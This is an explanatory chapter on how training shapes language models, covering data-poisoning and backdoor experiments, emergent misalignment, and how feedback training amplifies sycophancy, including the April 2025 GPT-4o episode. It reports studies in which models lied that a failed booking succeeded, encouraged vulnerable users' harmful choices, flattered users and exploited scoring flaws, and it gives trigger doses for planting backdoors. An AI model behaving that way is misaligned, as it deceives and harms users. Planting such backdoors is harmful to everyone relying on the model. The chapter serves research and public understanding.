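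### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

One language model has been trained partly in the way AlphaGo Zero was. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model earned rewards for passing these checks and for writing its reasoning before the answer in a simple format.

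Training compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where *r* is an answer's reward and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we count only correctness, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

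The model's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human competitors' average. Its answers grew longer, and it rechecked its work more frequently, often using the word "wait". DeepSeek had left out human solutions because it thought they might stop the model from finding better methods.

But the model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained on an enormous amount of human text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, credits the model's reasoning to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and notes that the training questions came from unknown sources. Pretraining supplied the language the model reasoned in and probably much of the mathematics. People also write "wait" and "alternatively" when they reconsider something, so the model presumably didn't invent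 such phrases.

The formula suggests why DeepSeek could not have started from random weights the way AlphaGo Zero did. A random network would write gibberish, so every answer in the group would get a reward of zero, and there would be no difference in reward to learn from. A game of Go always has a winner, even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. The pretrained model's initial accuracy of 15.6% gave reinforcement learning its first correct answers to build on.

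R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward didn't discourage this, because a correct answer earned the same reward in any language. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek had no automatic way to check.

DeepSeek put human guidance back to make a usable product, DeepSeek-R1. It began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and added a reward for sticking to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety, although its own language model made the preference judgments for helpfulness. DeepSeek applied these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer encouraged the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

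### Blind spots in self-taught programs

Training a program without human data doesn't make it reliable, even at Go. Lee's only win against AlphaGo followed his 78th move in the fourth game, which the program had assigned a low probability and handled badly. That version was first trained on human games, but programs that learned by self-play have more serious weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a very strong program that learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go in the ordinary sense. One of its tricks was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring, while KataGo did not respond to the danger. Human experts could learn this trick and win with it without a computer's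 help.

Self-play helps explain the weakness. Both players are versions of the same program, so they rarely reach positions that neither would choose, and if both misjudge one, neither exploits the mistake. More training against the attack didn't remove the underlying fault. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

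## Experiments that put harmful text into training data

DeepMind tested the value of human data by training a system without it. Other researchers have added a measured amount of harmful text to a model's training data and compared the result with a similar model trained without that text. Tay's case did not show how much bad input it takes to change a model, or whether the damage spreads beyond the subject of the bad examples. These data-poisoning experiments address both questions.

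Poisoning can make a model worse in general, or it can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The definition in MITRE's *Poison Training Data* mainly fits backdoors, since it describes hidden vulnerabilities that a trigger activates later. The amount of poisoned data needed depends heavily on which kind of poisoning it is.

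### Retraining chatbots on hostile users

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of the popular story about Tay. The researchers retrained two chatbots, both tiny by current standards, on conversations with users, some of whom were hostile. One was DD-BART, which they built themselves. It had 140 million weights and had learned from 13,118 conversations on websites for learners of English. The other, a 400-million-weight BlenderBot, was an early relative of BlenderBot 3 and had been trained by Facebook on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy.

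Other chatbots played the polite and hostile users, because recruiting people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The team generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each chatbot and trained it only on the users' side, so it learned to talk like its users. The team then gave each retrained bot 1,000 polite and 1,000 abusive conversations to continue, and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. The table shows the results when a specially trained toxic chatbot wrote the abuse.

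| Conversations containing abuse | DD-BART, after polite text | BlenderBot, after polite text | DD-BART, after abusive text | BlenderBot, after abusive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 9.58% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% | 37.80% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 40.06% |

Hostile users can corrupt a chatbot that learns from them, but a small number of hostile users mostly taught these bots to answer abuse with abuse. At the 1% dose, a polite user would hardly have noticed a change.

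A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a hostile user writes all five user turns in a conversation. Only the first insult follows polite text, and the other four follow insults. If 1% of conversations are hostile, about 0.2% of the training replies to polite text are toxic, but every reply to abusive text is. If 30% are hostile, the toxic share of replies to polite text rises to about 7.9%. BlenderBot's measured rates were 0.20% and 7.60%. The match is probably partly luck, since the hostile users in the experiment shared their conversations with polite ones, and DD-BART reached 22% at the 30% level. But it fits the earlier point that the abusive share of replies to a given kind of message matters, not the abusive share of the whole training set.

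The content of the abuse also mattered. When hostile users sent random toxic tweets instead of insults that fitted the conversation, a 30% dose made DD-BART give toxic replies to only 1.5% of polite texts. A crowd posting slurs at random may therefore be less dangerous to a learning chatbot than its volume suggests.

Weeks and colleagues also planted backdoors. When 10% of the training conversations contained abuse, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of polite messages that contained the trigger word and to 1.3% of those that didn't. BlenderBot largely resisted one version of the attack, with a toxic reply rate of 2% even when 30% of the conversations contained abuse, but another version raised the rate to 99.5%.

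All these rates are probably too low, because the classifier missed about a third of the toxic comments in its own test. The simulated users are a more serious weakness, since nobody knows whether real trolls would teach a bot more or less than a toxic chatbot does. Independent researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment with people. The same group later studied newer language models, and in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) they write that poisoning 1% of the training set is enough to make a chatbot toxic. The 2023 figures support this only for conversations that have already turned abusive.

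### 250 documents

A hostile user can easily supply 1% of a small chatbot's conversations, but would have to write billions of words to supply 1% of the text used to pretrain a large language model. Many people assumed that large models were fairly safe from poisoning because ordinary text would dilute the harmful text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into each training set. They repeated every combination three times and trained 72 models in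 all.

They measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

A model that gives every word a probability of 0.44 has a perplexity of 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Gibberish has a very high perplexity because each word is nearly impossible to predict. The team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

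The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which had 13 billion weights. For the smallest model they made up 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, but the results were much the same. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The team found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples it had seen, whether these made up 0.1% of the data or 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

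The pretraining result is easy to exaggerate. The planted behaviour was gibberish, which is a nuisance but not dangerous, and it appeared only after the trigger. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents can make a large model racist. The team also trained models to comply with harmful requests, which is more serious, but they did this through fine-tuning, where an attacker needs access to a much smaller and usually private dataset.

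### Number or percentage?

Souly and colleagues' results are consistent with the arithmetic of the abused bot. In that example, a million ordinary replies diluted 500 abusive ones almost to nothing because they answered the same prompt. But if a trigger phrase appears only in the 250 poisoned documents, gibberish follows it every time. Adding a billion clean documents doesn't change that, because none of them contains the phrase. The model still needs enough examples to learn the pattern, which is presumably why 100 documents failed.

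The percentage of harmful examples is the better guide to how a model answers ordinary prompts, because these also appear in the clean text. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the number of harmful examples is the better guide.

General damage is usually studied by percentage for this reason. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the damage as

$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1$$

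where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and each *P* is a model's perplexity on clean text. If poisoning raises perplexity from 20 to 21, the damage is 0.05. Even this relation isn't a fixed exchange rate, because a model's sensitivity to a given share changes with its size and with how long it has trained. A statement such as "1% bad data is harmless" therefore needs to specify the model and the harm.

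Nor are 250 poisoned documents enough for every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant something more harmful than gibberish. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer. The poison was meant to make these agents run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. In a single run with a rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the finished 4-billion-weight agent issued the harmful command on 1.4% of test prompts. The rate was 20% at 200 times that dose, or 0.1% of the training text, but only 0.8% at an intermediate dose, so the smallest figures are partly noise.

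### Does later training remove it?

A behaviour planted in pretraining reaches users only if it survives the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives realistic safety training. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text alone, the switch to German gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

Hu and colleagues followed the behaviour through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. They measured the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the share for the 4-billion-weight model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It had been low straight after pretraining because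 the model didn't yet know how to respond in the chat format. The model could act on the poison once clean training had taught it that format.

Counting the best of 32 attempts favors the attacker. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8% would produce the 92.7% success rate. The choice of trigger also made a large difference, since a rare string averaged only 10.5% over three runs. Models pretrained without poison never issued the command.

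The rate rose with size, from 13.1% for the 600-million-weight model to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for another kind of poison. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included a very small share of statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tested which company the models favoured in new sentences. After fine-tuning on clean data, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the 709-million-weight model.

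The two studies planted different behaviours and used different later training, so both trends may be real. A command tied to a trigger may be more likely to survive later training because clean examples don train the model to ignore it, while a general preference may shift as the model learns a new way of answering. Either way, developers can't assume that later training will remove poison or that a larger model will be safer.

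### Chosen doses and real ones

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider who posts text on the web can't be sure that it will get there. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on public web pages, using saved copies of pages so as not to post anything harmful. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of the text they placed in such comments survived conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived a standard set of filters. The overall chance is the product:

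$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Getting 250 documents into the training data would then take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which an automated campaign could manage. Getting in the roughly 500,000 documents that made up the 0.1% dose in Hu and colleagues' experiment would take nearly 400 million. The difference between a fixed number and a fixed percentage is thus the difference between a practical attack and a fantastical one.

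These estimates concern deliberate attacks. The ordinary insults and false claims already on the web seldom contain a unique trigger, so a result about 250 coordinated documents is weak evidence of what 250 scattered insults would do.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that a model can learn more than its examples show, so a developer can't always predict the damage by reading the training data. They first reported the effect in February 2025.

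Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

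The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" roughly means acting against the interests of users and of people in general. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough by itself. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same hostility elsewhere. (The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.)

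In the third comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the user's messages to ask explicitly for code with vulnerabilities, for example for teaching. Models trained on these examples did not show similar misalignment. The researchers therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers.

The rates warrant some caution because another language model judged the answers and the researchers chose the questions. They also acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But the effect is well established, because other groups have produced it by fine-tuning several families of models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

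### Why narrow examples have broad effects

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the intent behind flawed code could change what a model learns from it. Suppose a model attributes its training examples to either a helpful or a malicious assistant, and initially assigns the helpful one 10,000 times the probability. A helpful assistant slips an unrequested flaw into 1% of its code, and a malicious one into 50%. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so three examples multiply them by 125,000, making the malicious assistant 12.5 times as likely as the helpful one. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so the examples wouldn't change the odds.

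Researchers have found something similar to this calculation inside the models, although gradient descent doesn't literally perform it. Betley and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who broke a model's internal activity into separate features and found one that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Other teams found directions in a model's internal activity that they could add or subtract to increase or reduce misalignment. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the activity affects the behaviour.

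A model doesn't need safety training to have such a persona. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained, it became misaligned too. The persona presumably comes from pretraining text, in which people wrote the words of villains as well as helpers. If so, the 6,000 examples mostly brought out a character the model could already imitate, which would explain why so few examples had such a large effect.

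The persona explanation leaves questions open. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies from question to question, and that the original model's internal response to a question partly predicts how badly the fine-tuned model will answer it. They also tried different training schedules, but none taught the model the narrow task without the broad damage while fitting the training data equally well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions another approach, adding a term to the loss to discourage broad changes, so a narrow solution may exist even if ordinary training doesn't find it.

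### Diluting the bad examples

In the main experiment, every fine-tuning example was bad. A developer who collects examples from people would more likely get a few bad ones among many good ones. Betley and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found misalignment only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. Wang and colleagues also reportedly found that a little further training on good examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples were about a different subject.

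This makes emergent misalignment a poor model of what happens in pretraining. GPT-4o's pretraining data must have included a lot of insecure code, since people often write it, yet the model gave no misaligned answers before the fine-tuning. In a large and varied dataset, bad code comes from many authors, most of them careless rather than malicious, and appears alongside good code for similar tasks.

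But dilution doesn't always help. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe cases in which adding clean examples strengthened the effect of the poisoned ones. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each including the name Michael and answered with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Afterwards, the model rarely sounded old-fashioned on other subjects. The team then trained it on the same 600 examples plus 20,000 clean ones, which used other users' names and current bird names. This time, 71.9% of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael sounded like the 19th century, compared with 8.1% without the clean examples. Answers to other users were mostly unaffected.

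Suppose the model explains the old-fashioned style as *a* + *b*, where *a* is the effect of being asked about birds and *b* the effect of the name Michael. In the poisoned examples both are always present, so training requires only that

$$a+b=1$$

and the model can put most of the effect on *a*. The clean examples ask about birds without Michael and get modern answers, which forces *a* to 0 and therefore *b* to 1. A general question that mentions Michael but not birds then brings out the style in full. This is a simplified form of the explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose.

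The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The team used examples in which an assistant cheats on a task, paired with an instruction that asks it only to pass the grading script. Developers add such instructions to keep cheating from spreading, on the same principle as the innocent request for insecure code. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When only 20% of the examples involved cheating and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary instruction didn't change.

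Clean data protected ordinary users in both experiments, but it could also tie the bad behaviour more firmly to a trigger. The number of bad examples still mattered. In a version of the bird experiment with another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total number of examples the same reduced the share of old-fashioned answers from about 77% to 7.7%.

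Language models, not people, wrote most of the bad examples in this research, including the insecure code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers written by people, and it became broadly misaligned, but much of the misalignment occurred alongside incoherence. Betley and colleagues therefore list natural human data as a subject for future work. Human mistakes are more varied than a set of 6,000 generated flaws, and may be weaker evidence of a malicious author.

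## What happens when users' approval is the training signal

Ratings can mislead a system even when every user means well, whereas in the poisoning experiments somebody had to write the bad examples. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a reassuring answer is usually sincere and often can't tell that the answer is wrong, so screening out trolls won't fix the problem.

The usual way to train on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people giving feedback slightly prefer flattery, the finished model can develop a very strong tendency to flatter.

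### From comparisons to a reward

The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, they commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

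Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. This is the next-word loss again, applied to a choice between answers, and it has the same consequence, that the best prediction is the observed share. Suppose one answer flatters the user, the other is frank, and people prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. The reward gap that fits this is

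$$r_{\text{flattering}}-r_{\text{frank}}=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.405$$

The gap would be 0.405 whether people chose the flattering answer because it was kind, because it was better written, or because they shared the user's mistake.

### Staying close to the original model

Next comes reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the language model's answers. Since the reward model is only an approximation, chasing its score without limit could lead to very strange text. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the original model, and train for

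$$\text{average reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π stands for the new model's probabilities and π₀ for the original's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical. β sets the price.

The best possible result of this training has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes in terms equivalent to

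$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So the new probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). If one answer's reward is higher than another's by exactly β, training multiplies the odds between them by *e*, about 2.7. A large β keeps the model near where it started, and a small β lets the reward dominate. (Some authors use β for the inverse of this quantity, in which case a large β means a strong pull towards the reward.)

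Suppose the original model is equally likely to give the flattering and the frank answer, and β is 0.1. The odds of flattery become $e^{0.405/0.1}$, which is 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. The model flatters about 98% of the time, although 40% of people preferred the frank answer. Larger values of β give milder results.

| β | Odds of flattery | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
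| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model flatters exactly as often as people preferred flattery, which is what plain imitation would have produced. At lower values of β, it exaggerates their preference. The penalty for moving away from its starting point doesn't prevent this, because at β = 0.1, going from 50% to 98% flattery raises the average reward by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of only about 0.06.

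The result also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised the rate to about 37%.

The example is heavily simplified. It allows only two answers, but a real model can write many others, including ones that are both kind and frank. It also assumes that the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers collect a limited number of comparisons and stop training early. The most important simplification is that the preference is fixed at 60%, because flattering answers are often wrong and raters who notice will mark them down.

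Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the language model directly on people's choices with a simple loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* shows how to rearrange the formula for the optimum so that the language model's own probabilities replace the reward. This method saves work, but it has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so a 60% preference for flattery is no safer.

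### What real reward models prefer

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Roughly, this happens when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among those with high rewards. With light training, agreement increases if it receives a higher average reward than correction.

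Flattering answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than frank ones, because the formula uses log-odds, which lets a few lopsided losses outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 60% of people choose the flattering answer in each of nine comparisons, but only 1% choose it in a tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The nine wins contribute 3.65 in total and the loss contributes −4.60, so frank answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy training, the average matters less because the model increasingly produces the highest-scoring answers, and a handful of very highly rated flattering answers could reverse the result.

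Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers earned a higher reward on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated more answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

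The same procedure made the problem worse on a large minority of questions and better on the rest. After full reinforcement learning, the model was more sycophantic overall than before. The questions had known answers, so a rater could in principle have looked up who was right.

Shapira and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the bias. A rater may like an answer that feels supportive even when he knows better, or he may share the user's mistake and reward agreement with himself. They conjecture that if the second is common, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they did not test this. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings in this way.

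### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has described a case of this in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the main model at the time, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

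OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the update's release, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

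An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward could lead a model to flatter users most of the time. Suppose the main reward favours the frank answer by 0.3 and users' clicks favour the flattering one by 0.405. The company trains on a weighted average of the two, again with β = 0.1 and even starting odds. If clicks make up 20% of the average, the model flatters 17% of the time. If they make up 50%, it flatters 63% of the time. The increase comes only from the change in weighting, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

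OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the model's shift towards flattery. The popular version of the story, that thumbs-up clicks made ChatGPT a flatterer, is a stronger claim. OpenAI did not publish its real weights or a measurement of how much more often the updated model flattered people, and neither post reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, as xAI's engineers did with Grok's instructions.

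OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model before launch looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test before launch measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision wrong.

Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. But if people's approval pushed the model towards flattery, we should expect a more flattering model to get more approval. The trials could have caught a bug that annoyed users, but they were a poor way to catch a fault that users enjoyed.

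OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Its first post had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That promise addresses the cause more directly than the others, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than immediate approval, which users can give with a click.

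### Why people reward flattery

The 60% in the example is invented, but people do seem to prefer answers that take their side. The best evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* of how chatbots answer requests for personal advice.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every post selected, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. When given statements about harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position. On ordinary requests for advice, people's replies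 endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' replies did so much more often. The headline result, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, seems to be an average of the percentage-point differences in the three tests.

The team's preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, reports that the tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, some of them several times. ELEPHANT, a benchmark presented at a conference in 2026, also found sycophancy. According to *When the market asks no price*, models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases, depending on who was asking. This is a useful check because a model that merely had lenient moral standards would not switch sides with the user. But the benchmark may have tested older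 models than its publication date suggests, and these figures can't show how sycophantic the newest models are.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

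People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

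Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is one way such replies discourage people from making amends.

Participants still preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. The researchers explain this by saying that people want to think of themselves as decent and honourable. A flattering answer supports that belief without requiring them to change. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest", so at least some of them thought they had received a fair hearing and weren't knowingly choosing comfort over truth.

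The comparison didn't include a neutral chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other version's criticism. An AI that calls your behaviour unjustified for eight rounds may well make you more apologetic than talking to nobody would. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The experiments also recorded people's intentions just after a conversation, which may not match what they later did.

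These ratings can't be put into the Bradley–Terry formula, because each participant saw only one version instead of choosing between two. But they support the direction of the example, since people gave higher ratings to answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A company that trained on those ratings would get more such answers.

### Learning whom to please

Cheng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to flatter users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on user approval and observed what they learned. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which reacted positively or negatively, and the researchers trained it on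 the conversations with the strongest reactions.

In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to react badly when told about a failure. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds. In a third, users asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view it could infer the user held, however extreme.

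At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers admit this is unrealistic for people seeking something like therapy, since many would value hard truths. So they made most users sensible and only a few vulnerable. Even when just 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while treating the other 98% properly.

The 98% of users couldn't outvote the other 2% because the formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt here included a description of the user. If the model had no information about the user, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and annoy the rest, so training would discourage it. But when the description shows which kind of user is asking, the ratings from the 98% apply to different prompts. For the same reason, clean documents don't dilute poisoned ones when a rare trigger phrase appears only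 in the poisoned ones. In this case the user description acted as the trigger, though nobody planted it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety data into the training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They also had a second language model read the conversations and discard the harmful ones before training, and tested several versions of this filter, including one that judged by a set of written principles. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot more often talked users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful.

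Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test prompts didn't sound like those users. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

The obvious weakness of this study is that its users were simulated. A language model told to play a gullible patient may be easier to please, and easier to recognise, than a real patient. The researchers also picked settings where they expected trouble. They repeated the main result with larger models of up to 27 billion weights, but running the experiment on real people in distress would be hard to defend. We can conclude that a model trained on approval can learn to find and exploit a small group of users,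 but we don't know whether this has happened with any commercial chatbot.

### Ratings as a way to poison a model

Users can also give dishonest ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can partly influence what a model writes and approve a false statement whenever one appears. If the company later trains on those ratings, the model can repeat the false statement to all users. So collecting reactions instead of text, which stops users from writing the training examples themselves, gives less protection than Cursor's experience suggested.

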